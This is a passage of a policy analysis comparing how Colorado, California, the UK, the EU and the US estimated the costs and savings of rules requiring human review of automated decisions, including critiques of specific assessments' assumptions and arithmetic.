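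The staff could fairly have said that they did not know how many people would ask for a review or how long one would take, since the state had not yet written the rules. They could still have given a cost per review, as German officials may do.

### Why the estimates were so far apart

Most of the gap between zero and $5 million comes from disagreement about which software the law covered. Legislative staff thought in 2024 that it covered none of the state's existing systems, the courts thought it covered almost everything they did on a computer, and other agencies still disagreed with one another a year later. Changing a definition could remove a cost immediately. Both SB 25-318 and HB 25B-1008 would have eliminated the courts' half-time position by clarifying that the law did not apply to probation's software.

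Between 2024 and 2025, suppliers also added generative AI to ordinary office products that the state already used. This created work for the Office of Information Technology, because someone had to list these products and judge the risk of each one. But a word processor that can draft letters does not decide who receives a benefit, and the notes do not give the number of decision-making systems that had gained AI features the law would cover. The new software also does not explain the courts' request, because the courts had asked for nearly the same number of staff in 2024.

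Some of the gap is due only to timing. Colorado's fiscal year starts in July, so a duty that was set to begin in February 2026 fell in the second budget after the law passed, and the staff could truthfully write that the first required no appropriation. The legislature then changed the date, which moved the cost into yet another budget.

The agencies' own interests are the hardest cause to assess. A department that says a new law will create a lot of work may receive more staff, and it loses little by asking. The Joint Budget Committee seems to have been sceptical, since it gave the courts a fourteenth of what they requested. The Office of Information Technology's figures also give some cause for doubt. It wanted $5.4 million a year under both SB 25B-004, which covered far more software than the existing law, and HB 25B-1009, which restricted the law to two subjects. This could be because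 the office would have to examine every system in either case to find out which ones the law covered, and its estimate for HB 25B-1009 did assume a complete review. But a complete review should become cheaper after the first year, and the office described the $5.4 million as an annual cost.

The governor, whose office includes the Office of Information Technology, also had an interest in a high figure, having already asked legislators in May 2025 to postpone the law. A bill's supporters have an interest in a low figure, because a bill that costs nothing does not compete with others for money. In May 2026 the legislature had $42.3 million set aside for bills outside the main budget. A bill like SB 25B-004 would have used about a sixth of that, while SB 26-189 used a thousandth.

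Disagreement over scope is enough to explain most of the gap, and the agencies' interests probably influenced which interpretation each preferred. None of this proves that anyone distorted a number, and the Department of Law went against the supposed pattern when it halved its own request for SB 26-189 after the staff had accepted the higher one.

### Minimal, absorbable and indeterminate

Fiscal notes often describe a cost in words instead of a number. Readers can easily take three of the most common terms to mean there is no cost.

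Analysts call a cost "minimal" when they consider it too small to need new money. The Congressional Budget Office sets an upper limit on the amounts it marks with an asterisk, but the Colorado notes give no limit for "minimal." Analysts may also use the word when they lack the information to make an estimate. In the note on HB 25B-1008, the Colorado Legislative Council Staff wrote that they could not determine how many extra discrimination complaints the bill would cause, then assumed in the next sentence that the number would be minimal.

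An "absorbable" cost is one that an agency can meet with its existing staff and money. Colorado's notes use the phrase "within existing resources". The work still takes time, so employees have to do less of something else. In 2024, the staff expected the Department of Law to handle complaints about AI by prioritizing among all its deceptive trade practice complaints. With human review, caseworkers would face the same trade-off. If a benefits office absorbed 500 reviews of 90 minutes each, its caseworkers would spend 750 hours on them, or about two-fifths of one employee's year. The office could let new applications wait or cut each review to ten minutes, which might be too short for meaningful review.

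"Indeterminate" means that analysts cannot estimate the amount, which could be zero or several million dollars. Colorado's notes usually use the phrase "cannot estimate", for example about the income from fines of up to $20,000 per violation. The summary table for SB 26-189 lists state revenue as $0, although the text below it says that revenue may increase. Someone who reads only the table will mistake an unknown amount for zero. The first note on SB 25B-004 avoided this problem by putting "at least" before its totals.

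### Costs to everyone else

Even a perfect fiscal note would omit most of the cost of Colorado's right to human review, because private lenders, landlords and employers will do much of the reviewing. The notes cover these businesses only as possible defendants. In both 2024 and 2026, the staff assumed that companies would obey the law, so few cases would reach the courts. That assumption keeps the state's estimated costs low, but it also means that companies will spend whatever the law requires, which the notes do not count.

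Laws on health insurance divide the costs in the same way. California's SB 1120 of 2024 requires a doctor or another qualified clinician, not software alone, to decide that a treatment is medically unnecessary. Insurers pay these clinicians. The state pays its own inspectors and bears the cost of the clinicians' reviews only where it buys the insurance, as it does for Medicaid patients. Colorado's new law avoids most of this expense by exempting organisations that fall under federal health privacy law, except in their decisions about employment. It also treats insurers as compliant if they follow the state's existing rules on algorithms.

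Colorado's fiscal notes rarely give an amount for local governments' costs. In August 2025 the staff acknowledged that SB 25B-004 would cost cities, counties and school districts money, but had no time to find out how much. The 2026 note does not list local governments among those affected, although they help the state check who qualifies for Medicaid. If a county employee has to reconsider a Medicaid refusal, the county may pay for a review that the state's estimate omits.

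## California's estimate for rules on automated decisions

California requires its agencies to estimate the business costs that Colorado's fiscal notes leave out. A standardized regulatory impact assessment is required when a rule's expected costs and benefits together exceed $50 million. It covers compliance costs and effects on jobs, investment and innovation, and it compares the proposal with a looser and a stricter version. The agency must publish the Department of Finance's comments and any replies. Unlike Colorado's legislative staff, the agency that commissions the assessment also wants the rule, so it has an interest in low estimates of costs and high estimates of benefits.

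The privacy agency's package was well above the threshold, at more than $4 billion in an early calculation. Behnke and colleagues' August 2024 assessment covers the new rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), risk assessments and cybersecurity audits, plus some updates to older privacy rules. The state had made a similar assessment in 2019 for its first privacy regulations.

### How many businesses use the software

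Behnke and colleagues estimated that California's privacy law applies to 52,326 businesses in the state. Of these, 24,667 have revenue above about $28 million a year. Almost all the others are smaller firms in industries where a company might plausibly buy, sell or share the personal information of 100,000 people. The researchers counted every small firm in those industries and admitted that this was probably far too many. Leaving out firms with fewer than five employees would have cut the number of small firms from about 27,000 to about 5,500.

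No data were available on how many of the 52,326 businesses used automated decision-making technology (ADMT) in ways the draft rules covered, so California's estimate averages the results from three assumed shares.

| Share that must comply | Businesses | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13,082 | $358 million |
| 50% | 26,163 | $715 million |
| 100% | 52,326 | $1.43 billion |
| Average of the three | about 30,500 | $835 million |

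Using the average means assuming that 58 per cent of businesses must comply. Nobody had evidence for that number. Adding a 10 per cent scenario to the average would have lowered the estimate to about $660 million.

### One quarter of a software developer's year

The draft gave businesses four main tasks:

- test facial recognition and similar technology for accuracy and discrimination, and train staff to use it properly;
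- tell people about the software before using it on them;
- let people opt out, with at least two ways of doing so;
- explain to people who ask how the software reached its output about them.

Behnke and colleagues priced these tasks together. They assumed that a business would need about a quarter of a year to comply, with someone working four to six hours a day for 60 days. At a software developer's wage of $91.14 an hour, those 240 to 360 hours cost between $21,874 and $32,810, with a midpoint of about $27,300. The researchers based the hours on their own understanding of the rules and compared them with figures from industry experts on the audits and risk assessments.

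A developer can build an opt-out page, but may not be the right person to explain to a tenant why they were rejected. The estimate also assumes the same number of hours for a data broker with three employees as for a large bank. Like the EU's fixed cost per system, it doesn't account for how many people make requests.

The researchers assumed that after the first year, costs would fall to 30 per cent of the initial amount, or 90 hours a year for each business, and then gradually to 15 per cent, or 45 hours. They expected businesses to use much more ADMT over the same period. But they also expected other governments to pass similar laws, so businesses would bear some of the cost even without California's rules.

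### Appeals without reviewers

The draft already let a business offer an appeal to a qualified human reviewer instead of the opt-out, but only for important decisions, such as those on loans and jobs. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), the reviewer had to consider relevant information from the applicant, and the business had to make it easy to appeal and respond within set deadlines.

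Behnke and colleagues described this exception in their introduction but skipped it when they picked out the provisions of the opt-out section that would cost money. Their cost estimate includes appeals only as something a business must mention in a notice to people it has refused, with no time for anyone to hear an appeal.

This omission would be easier to defend if the estimate had included the full cost of opt-outs. Offering appeals was voluntary, so a business would presumably do it only if it cost less than accepting opt-outs, and the full cost of opt-outs would therefore have set a ceiling on the cost of appeals. But the estimate includes only the cost of the system for receiving opt-outs. It also leaves out the work that follows an opt-out, such as an employee assessing a loan application by hand.

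The hypothetical lender from earlier sections, with 1,000 appeals a year at half an hour each, would need 500 hours of review. At $42.67 an hour, the wage the researchers used for compliance officers, this would cost about $21,300 a year. The researchers allowed only $4,100 to $8,200 for all ADMT duties after the first year. If 5 per cent of the lender's 100,000 applicants opted out instead, deciding their applications by hand at half an hour each would cost about $107,000.

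### The rest of the package

Cybersecurity audits account for most of the total. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* gives the cost of each part.

| Part | Hours per business | Hourly pay | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | 750–1,250 | $75–290 | $2.05 billion | $308–615 million |
| ADMT | 240–360 | $91.14 | $835 million | $125–250 million |
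| Updates to older rules | – | – | $369 million | – |
| Risk assessments | 120 | $56.40 | $207 million | $31–62 million |
| **Total** | | | **$3.5 billion** | |

The agency estimated the total cost over ten years at $9.725 billion. Based on the yearly figures in the table, the rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) account for between $2 billion and $3.1 billion of that.

The audits apply to 25,167 businesses. Behnke and colleagues assumed that those with revenue under $100 million would use their own staff and spend $56,250 each, while those above $1 billion would pay outside auditors $362,500. They cut the estimated cost by 30 per cent for businesses that already used a recognised security framework.

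Risk assessments matter more for human review, because a business would have to complete one before using ADMT for an important decision. It would have to weigh the benefits against the risks to people's privacy and record the role humans play. Behnke and colleagues acknowledged that a complete assessment usually takes several employees months, but they counted only 120 hours, or $6,768. They put the rest in the baseline, reasoning that laws against unfair business practices already require companies to consider whether a practice does more harm than good. They probably subtracted too much, because a law can forbid harmful practices without making every company study its own, and many companies will start that work only when a rule requires it.

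### Savings from fewer cybercrimes

The researchers estimated that the package would save $1.5 billion in 2027 and $66.3 billion in 2036. All of these savings come from preventing seven kinds of cybercrime, including ransomware and identity theft. They calculated them in three steps:

1. They projected the losses that Californians report to the FBI, from $2.4 billion in 2027 to $105.2 billion in 2036.
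2. They multiplied the losses by five, because only about a fifth of one ransomware gang's victims had reported the crime.
3. They assumed that audits and risk assessments would prevent 12.6 per cent of the losses.

The 12.6 per cent comes from an IBM survey in which organisations that widely ignored security rules lost more to a data breach than the average organisation. Ignoring the rules may not have caused the larger losses, since these organisations may also have been badly run in other ways.

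The first step contains a mathematical mistake. To find the yearly growth rate, the researchers divided the total growth between 2016 and 2023 by the number of years. They then compounded that rate, which greatly overstates growth. Suppose losses rise from $100 to $800 in seven years. Total growth is 700 per cent, which the researchers' formula converts to 100 per cent a year. But losses that grow by 100 per cent a year double every year, and after seven years they reach $12,800. The correct compound rate is about 35 per cent.

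With the multiplication by five, the projection implies that these seven crimes would cost California $526 billion in 2036. Californians reported losing less than $2.2 billion to internet crime of all kinds in 2023.

None of the savings come from the ADMT rules. Behnke and colleagues found no data for estimating the rules' benefits, so they described benefits such as less discrimination and more control over personal information without giving them a dollar value. If the agency had proposed the ADMT rules separately, the assessment would have shown a first-year cost of $835 million and no benefit in dollars. Neither the package's large surplus nor the lack of a dollar figure for the ADMT rules' benefits is evidence of whether those rules are worth their cost.

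### What the Chamber and the Department of Finance objected to

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, commissioned a critique of the estimate from Capitol Matrix Consulting. The critique, *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* (Genest and Williams, 2024), predicted "a substantial net loss to businesses, consumers and governments". The Chamber summarised its objections in *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers*.

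The consultants thought the assessment set the pay of employees and outside auditors too low. The assessment's own calculations support the criticism about employees. Behnke and colleagues multiplied salaries by 1.75 to cover benefits, equipment and other expenses when they estimated what the privacy agency would spend on its staff, but they used wages alone for the developers who would do the ADMT work. Applying the same multiplier to the developers' wages would raise the first-year cost of ADMT from $835 million to about $1.46 billion.

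Behnke and colleagues deliberately left out costs to companies that sell to Californians but have no premises in the state, because they read the law as requiring an estimate for California businesses. The consultants also objected that the assessment left out productivity lost when people opt out. This is their best point about ADMT, because businesses would have to keep doing the work of deciding by hand for as long as people opted out.

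**Innovation.** The consultants cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise world output by 7 per cent, or an extra $400 billion a year for California by 2036. They argued that discouraging even a small fraction of ADMT use would cost tens of billions of dollars. This argument is much weaker, because the forecast covers all kinds of AI, including many that make no decisions about people, and because it assumes that the rules would discourage ADMT use.

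**Savings.** The consultants said an "arithmetical error" had greatly inflated the cybercrime losses. The growth formula fits that description. The consultants also argued that the research cited in the assessment did not support its claims about how much audits reduce crime.

CalChamber's *California Privacy Protection Agency’s Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation* says that the agency expected businesses to pay $14 billion over ten years, but the agency's notice says $9.725 billion. Adding the first year's $3.5 billion to ten years at the average of about $1 billion gives roughly $14 billion, but this counts the first year twice because the average already includes it.

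The California Department of Finance focused on the model of the whole economy. Besides raising the error in tax percentages described earlier, it asked why investment would first fall by 5.5 per cent and then rise by nearly 36 per cent, and requested more detail on which industries would lose jobs. It did not question the estimated hours for ADMT, the three scenarios or the missing cost of appeals.

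In its reply, the California Privacy Protection Agency corrected the tax table. It attributed the growth in investment to the cybercrime savings, which averaged $18.6 billion a year, and conceded that "we optimistically assume the savings are reinvested in California". Finance had noticed an implausible result of the inflated savings, but the agency defended the result without rechecking the growth rate behind it.

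### The rules become narrower

The agency's board was divided when it voted on 8 November 2024 to proceed with the package, according to Akin Gump's *CPPA Opens Public Comment Period for Proposed AI Regulations*. Much of the dispute was about scope. The draft covered software that replaced human decisions or "substantially facilitated" them, so a company where a person made every decision could still have to comply.

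In *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), CalChamber asked the agency to cover only important decisions made without human involvement. It argued that software does not decide anything when it merely informs a person, for example by spotting missing parts of a benefits application so that a case manager can ask for them. It also argued that a decision is not automated if a person can overturn it.

Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the agency on 23 April 2025. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) quotes him as urging the board to issue the regulations voters had called for without going beyond them.

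In May the agency published a narrower text. It removed "substantially facilitate" from the definition and dropped the ADMT duties for targeted advertising and for training software. In comments published by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025), the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, welcomed "many changes" but still had objections. The board approved the rules on 24 July, and CalChamber said it was disappointed.

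The 2024 assessment could not show how much money this narrowing would save, because neither of its alternatives for ADMT changed how much human involvement would take a decision outside the rules. The looser alternative removed only advertising, which lowered the first-year cost to between $286 million and $1.1 billion. The stricter alternative added hours and made every business comply, which put the cost at $1.8 billion to $2.9 billion.

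The California Privacy Protection Agency did not have to write a new assessment. The Department of Finance had told it to report any significant changes on a standard form, which the agency signed in August 2025.

| Estimate | November 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to businesses over ten years | $9.725 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Highest initial cost, small business | $92,896 | $38,225 |
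| Highest initial cost, larger or typical business | $122,666 | $65,312 |
| Later yearly cost, larger or typical business | $26,015 | $20,431 |
| Savings over ten years | about $186 billion | $282 billion |

The form has no separate figure for ADMT. The highest initial cost for a typical business fell by about $57,000, more than twice the $27,300 that Behnke and colleagues had allowed for ADMT. Removing the ADMT cost would explain less than half of that drop, so other duties must also have become cheaper.

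The estimated savings rose by half even though the rules had become narrower, mainly because the ten-year period moved from 2027–2036 to 2028–2037. Projected savings grew so fast over the period that 2037 alone contributed $111 billion, nearly two-fifths of the total.

The comparison with the alternatives also stopped making sense. According to the form, the stricter alternative would save much less than the adopted rules ($186 billion), and the looser one would cost much more ($7.8 billion). The agency had probably updated its estimate for the final rules but not its 2024 estimates for the alternatives.

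### Human involvement as a way out

Under the final rules, a business "substantially" replaces human decision-making when it uses the software's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

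CalChamber got most of the scope it wanted, but the final rules did not adopt its test. Under that test, a lender could have avoided the rules by employing someone able to overturn refusals, even if that person never opened a file. The final definition requires the person to actually review the refusals. Its conditions are close to meaningful review, although they do not specify how much time a reviewer must have for each case.

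A business that meets these conditions for every decision does not have to give anyone an ADMT notice, an opt-out or an explanation. Offering appeals exempts a business only from the opt-out. The lender would not be fully exempt if people checked only refusals, because decisions to grant loans also count.

Whether reviewing every decision costs less than complying with the ADMT rules depends mostly on how many decisions a business makes. If a compliance officer paid $42.67 an hour spent five minutes on each of the lender's 100,000 applications, the reviews would cost about $356,000 a year. Complying with the rules would cost far less, even with 1,000 appeals. For a property company that screens 1,000 tenants a year, the same reviews would cost about $3,600, less than the $4,100 to $8,200 a year that the 2024 assessment implies for compliance.

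Five minutes may be too short to analyse a tenant's file. At half an hour per file, reviews would cost the property company $21,300 a year, more than complying would. The exemption saves such a company money only if its reviews are quick or its staff already read every file.

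## Estimates of the savings from requiring less human review

When a government relaxes a duty, officials estimate the saving with the same calculation they use for costs, multiplying the hours of work no longer required by the wage. If the hypothetical lender spends €16,000 a year on 1,000 appeals, abolishing appeals saves €16,000 a year.

Ending a requirement to hear appeals saves a lender only what it was actually spending on them. If officials forecast 1,000 appeals but only 200 people appealed, abolishing the right to appeal saves the €3,200 spent on those 200 appeals. If the lender keeps hearing appeals because they catch its own mistakes, it saves nothing. In either case, it can't recover what it spent on building an appeals page. The calculation also leaves out the loss to applicants whom the software wrongly refused, who may lose the chance of a loan.

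### The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act

Until February 2026, UK law had the same general ban on fully automated decisions as Article 22 of the GDPR, with the same narrow exceptions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the ban with rules that mostly allow such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The safeguards include human intervention for people who ask for it.

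What a business saves depends on what it did before. If the hypothetical lender were British and had avoided the ban by having an employee spend ten minutes reviewing each refusal, it could now review only appeals. Its yearly cost would fall from about €107,000 to €16,000. A lender that already used the exception for contracts would save nothing. A lender whose staff clicked "approve" after a few seconds would save little. Under the Act, a decision is automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", so this lender would have to offer the safeguards and might pay more than before.

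*Data (Use and Access) Act* (2024), the official impact assessment by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimates that the Act will save businesses a net £281 million a year, with £307 million in benefits and £26 million in costs. That figure covers the whole Act, including its measures on digital identity checks, data-sharing schemes and a map of underground pipes and cables. The summary says that compliance savings will go especially to firms that do research or use AI, but it gives no separate figure for automated decisions.

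The department acknowledged that it had to make assumptions where evidence was lacking, and it tested them by varying the inputs. The whole Act's estimated net benefit to society over ten years ranges from £3.2 billion to £20.1 billion (£18.8 billion in one paragraph), with a best estimate of £10.6 billion. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks such assessments, rated the October 2024 version fit for purpose, according to DSIT's *Data (Use and Access) Act* page of supporting documents. The government plans to review the Act within five years, which would be the first chance to compare the savings with what businesses spent.

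The same Act creates review work for the police. DSIT estimated what it would cost them to introduce "the ability to actively review automated decisions". It is hard to tell from the summary whether the total includes this cost, because the table of costs has several entries for police and intelligence work and labels one of them "Monetised but not included in calcs".

The assessment gives no monetary value for lost protection. Its table of benefits lists "Privacy, trust and individual data rights" without an amount, and the department discussed the possible effect on people's trust and the wider impact on individuals only in words. The total in pounds therefore includes nothing for people harmed by automated decisions.

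DSIT did estimate the cost of one risk of weaker protection. The EU lets personal data flow freely to the UK because it considers British data protection adequate. If the EU withdrew that status because of the Act, UK businesses would face one-off costs of £190 million to £460 million and lose £210 million to £420 million a year in export revenue. DSIT left these amounts out of its total because it could not say how likely the loss of status was or when it might happen, and it thought the Act was compatible with keeping it. Lost exports are revenue, not profit, so they can't be subtracted directly from the £281 million, but they are large enough that the total alone leaves out something important.

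### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules and relax several other duties. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates the savings.

| Change | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone the high-risk rules until technical standards are ready | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| End companies' duty to make sure staff understand AI | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
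| Simplify documents for mid-sized companies | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| End registration of systems exempt from the high-risk rules | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 |
| Move some supervision from member states to the EU's AI Office | 62 employees × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| **Total** | | **€297.2–433.2 million** |

These estimates include no savings on human oversight. The delay would only postpone deployers' duty to assign trained people to oversee high-risk systems. The €200–600 million in the first row is the Commission's 2021 forecast of what providers would pay, including for outside checks. That forecast left out oversight, which makes the delay look less valuable to business. By the rough calculation in the section on the EU's estimate, overseeing high-risk systems would cost €150 million to €445 million a year, so deployers could save €200 million to €590 million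 by leaving the systems without the required oversight during a 16-month delay.

**The delay.** The saving in the first row is a percentage of a forecast, and nobody had spent the money. The European Commission conceded that there were "no reliable calculations for compliance costs", because most of the Act did not yet apply. The 34 per cent comes from a survey of companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early. It asked how much more compliance would cost without technical standards:

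- 20 per cent expected an increase of more than 80 per cent;
- 13.33 per cent expected 50 to 80 per cent;
- 26.67 per cent expected 20 to 50 per cent;
- the other 40 per cent gave no figure.

Taking 80 per cent for the first group and the midpoints for the next two gives an average of 34 per cent, but only if everyone who gave no figure counts as expecting no increase. Among those who gave a figure, the average is about 57 per cent, which would raise the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. The survey also had only 44 responses in all, and the percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 respondents answered this question.

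The Commission counted the saving from the delay for too long. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), it announced that the whole digital package could save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. That total adds the one-off savings to three years of yearly savings, using the top of each range. It therefore includes the delay's €204 million yearly saving three times, or €612 million. But the law as adopted delays the rules by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by 12 months for regulated products. At €204 million a year, even a 16-month delay would save only €272 million.

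The adopted law also weakens the reason for expecting a saving. The Commission had proposed applying the rules once standards and guidance were ready, or by a final deadline if they were not. The legislators set fixed dates instead. If the standards are not ready by those dates, companies will still pay the extra cost.

Staff training, in the second row, accounts for between half and three-quarters of the total. It is the only large item based on a duty that companies already had to meet, which had applied since February 2025. In the same survey, 36 per cent of respondents put their extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and 17 per cent at €10,000 to €50,000. The Commission settled on an average of up to €1,000, because large companies were overrepresented in the survey and many companies would train their staff anyway. Both are good reasons for a lower figure, but no calculation connects them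 to €1,000, and using €500 instead would halve the saving.

The €2,000 in the third row is a quarter of the €8,000 for documentation and information in the Commission's 2021 figures. In 2021, the Commission deducted about a third of the cost for work providers would do anyway. It mistakenly left out this deduction when it turned the cost into a saving. Including it would reduce the €2.5 million to about €1.7 million.

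The European Commission gave no savings estimate for the proposed change most closely related to human review, and said it could not give precise figures for its GDPR changes. Some companies had avoided using the GDPR's contract exception for automated decisions because a person could have made the same decision. The change, in a separate proposal in the package, would confirm that companies can use the exception even then. Applicants would keep the right to human review afterwards.

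The calculation also has no entry for effects on people affected by AI. The Commission accepted that the delay could postpone the Act's protection of fundamental rights, but judged this proportionate because applying the rules on time might be unworkable or extremely expensive. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the package's savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and warns that other effects could outweigh the savings. The charge of one-sidedness is hard to dispute for the AI changes, because every entry in the table is a saving.

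### US rules on AI in health records

A hospital's record software may include a tool that predicts which patients are developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In January 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued rules that covered such tools if they came with certified record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals and doctors in some Medicare programmes must use certified products. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives the rules' definition of these tools, which covers technology that learns relationships from "training or example data" and uses them to predict, classify or recommend.

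The rules required developers to manage the tool's risks and to tell users how it was designed and tested and how to use it. A doctor could use this information to decide when to overrule the tool, but the rules did not require anyone to review its predictions.

In December 2025, HHS proposed to drop these duties. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) uses the hours that the department had predicted in 2024 to calculate the savings.

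| Yearly saving | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance hours per product | 211 | 442 |
| Hours spent updating information and managing risks, per product | 0 | 1,370 |
| **Total hours per product** | **211** | **1,812** |
| **232 products at $139 an hour** | **$6.8 million** | **$58.4 million** |

The first row starts from the 2024 prediction that a developer would need 2,200 to 4,600 hours to build the required functions. HHS assumed that maintaining them takes 12 per cent of those hours each year and that its proposal would remove 80 per cent of the maintenance. It cited no measurements for either percentage. The second row uses the 2024 prediction unchanged. The estimate multiplies the forecast hours per product by 232, the number of products counted in the certification register.

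The department's hourly rate is twice a software developer's average wage, to cover benefits and overheads. California's estimate for its ADMT rules used the wage alone, so it puts a far lower cost on an hour of a developer's time, even though California was imposing a duty and the department was removing one. Doubling the wage is more realistic, and the department did so consistently, but the difference in method makes it misleading to compare the two governments' figures.

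The department was right not to count the original development work as a saving, because dropping the duties does not recover money already spent. If its 2024 prediction was correct, building the functions for 232 products cost between $71 million and $148 million at the same rate.

HHS did look beyond its old forecast for another requirement, that developers test whether users could operate parts of their software safely. In 2015, officials estimated that this testing would cost $5.0 million to $6.7 million. Developers later reported that some of them had repeatedly spent over $200,000 each. HHS now estimates that removing the requirement would save $22.1 million to $33.1 million a year. The new estimate is probably more accurate, although it relies on reports from companies that wanted the requirement removed.

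The treatment of benefits is much harder to defend. In 2024 the department predicted that better information would lead hospitals to choose more accurate tools, saving up to $3 billion over ten years for sepsis alone. By late 2025 it had concluded that these benefits were not appearing. It found no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened the information, and developers reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use it.

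The developers may well be right about busy clinicians, but the information had been available for less than a year, and the department cited no study of its effect. Publishing test results can also lead developers to test more carefully, even if no doctor reads them. The department dropped its forecast of the benefits for lack of evidence but kept its forecast of the costs, which was no better supported, and counted those costs as savings. The forecast benefit was $3 billion over ten years, or $300 million a year. If even a fifth of that was real, losing it would cost more than the highest estimated saving.

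The department expected its proposal to cost only $284,132, for the time that people would spend reading the new rule. Its estimate therefore does not include any costs from undetected sepsis. It assumed that developers would invest their savings in new technology rather than charge hospitals less for software, although in earlier rules it had assumed that developers might pass costs on to their customers.

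The AI duties are a small part of the proposal, which would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification requirements and revise seven, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. eCQI Resource Center's *HHS Releases the HTI-5 Proposed Rule* estimates the proposal's total saving at $1.53 billion over time.

### A model that includes trust

The UK government had already paid for a model meant to weigh customers' trust in AI against compliance costs. The model, which Frontier Economics built in 2022, estimates how AI rules would change the revenue of British AI firms compared with having no rules. Rules can affect revenue by banning products, raising costs, changing how much customers trust AI, and making investors more or less certain about the market.

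In the model, firms first see what compliance will cost, then decide how much of that cost to add to their prices, how much research to cut and whether to leave the market. Investors adjust their funding at the same time, which changes revenue a year later. Customers then react to the higher prices, but they may also trust AI more because the government regulates it. If they do, they buy more AI and share more data, which raises productivity. Running the model in reverse for a law that relaxes the rules would therefore produce a loss of trust as well as a saving.

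The result depends heavily on how much trust changes. Frontier Economics counted 1,506 British AI firms in 2020, with revenue of £7.83 billion. It assumed that a small firm makes two AI products, a medium-sized one five and a large one ten, which gives about 4,100 products. Even if all of them were high-risk and each cost £13,173 to make compliant, the total would be £54 million, or 0.7 per cent of revenue. A change in trust that raised or lowered sales by 0.7 per cent would have an equally large effect on revenue. A survey is unlikely to be precise enough to predict such a small change.

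The consultants called their results "indications rather than projections". They used AI firms' revenue as a stand-in for the effect on the whole economy because they lacked the data to measure productivity directly. For companies that build AI for their own use, such as a bank that develops its own credit-scoring software, they estimated only compliance costs. This is a large gap because the model assumes that 40 per cent of British businesses' AI spending goes on in-house development.

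Even so, the model is more balanced than the other estimates here because it can assign a monetary value to protection. But it measures that value by AI firms' sales. A tenant wrongly rejected by screening software is seldom the software company's customer, so the model includes the harm only if hearing about such cases discourages other people from buying AI or sharing their data.

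## Estimated costs against realized costs

Officials who calculate the savings from relaxing a rule often reuse the forecast of what the rule would cost, so any error in the forecast carries over into the savings. Finding such errors requires comparing the forecast with the realized cost, which is what compliance cost once the rule was in force. The AI Act's oversight duties do not apply yet, and the rights to review in Colorado and California do not start until January 2027, so the best evidence comes from older rules on pollution, workplace safety and company accounts.

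### What a fair test needs

Suppose officials forecast that 100 lenders will each spend €16,000 a year on hearing appeals, or €1.6 million in total. To test this forecast, a researcher would wait until the right to appeal had taken effect, then find out how many of those lenders heard appeals and how much they spent on them.

It is easy to make mistakes when comparing estimated costs with realized costs. Legislators may have changed the duty after officials estimated its cost. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, cite a study of 12 US rules in which agencies made cost-saving changes to every rule during its development. They suspect that agencies often fail to update the cost estimate after such changes. A survey of realized costs may also cover different companies from the forecast, such as only the largest. Some studies presented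 as retrospective only compare an early forecast with a later one.

Even accurate figures on spending do not give the cost of the law, because some lenders would have heard appeals anyway. A researcher has to estimate what lenders would have spent without the law, just as the forecasters did. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, considers this the hardest part of the work. One method is to compare organisations that a rule covers with similar ones that it does not. A researcher could, for example, compare lenders in Colorado with lenders in a state that has no right of appeal to a human. But a national lender might offer appeals everywhere to keep its procedures simple, and the comparison would then make the law look cheaper than it was.

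A forecast of the total can also be right by accident. Harrington and colleagues show this with imaginary factories, and the same reasoning works for the 100 lenders:

| Outcome | Lenders that comply | Cost for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 100 | €16,000 | €1.6 million |
| Reviews take half as long as expected | 100 | €8,000 | €0.8 million |
| Half of the lenders ignore the law | 50 | €16,000 | €0.8 million |
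| Half ignore it, and reviews take twice as long | 50 | €32,000 | €1.6 million |

In the last row, both inputs are wrong by a factor of two, but the errors cancel and the total is exactly right. The two middle rows have the same total of €0.8 million, but in one of them half of the lenders ignore the law and their applicants get no review. A critic who saw only the total could say in either case that the government had exaggerated the cost.

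### Why officials rarely look back

US agencies have little reason to check their own forecasts. Harrington and colleagues point out that no general law requires it, and that checking takes staff time and may embarrass the agency. The White House had reviewed 190 major rules since 1981, according to its *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* (2005). Each had estimated costs or benefits of over $100 million a year for business or for state and local governments. As far as the White House budget office knew, nobody had ever checked the estimates for most of these rules against experience.

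Every administration since President Carter's has urged agencies to reassess their old rules, but the resulting reviews rarely measured costs and benefits (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*). The number of good studies depends on the standard of evidence. The White House's budget office found usable evidence for 47 rules, but Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, accepted the evidence for only five, all of them road safety rules.

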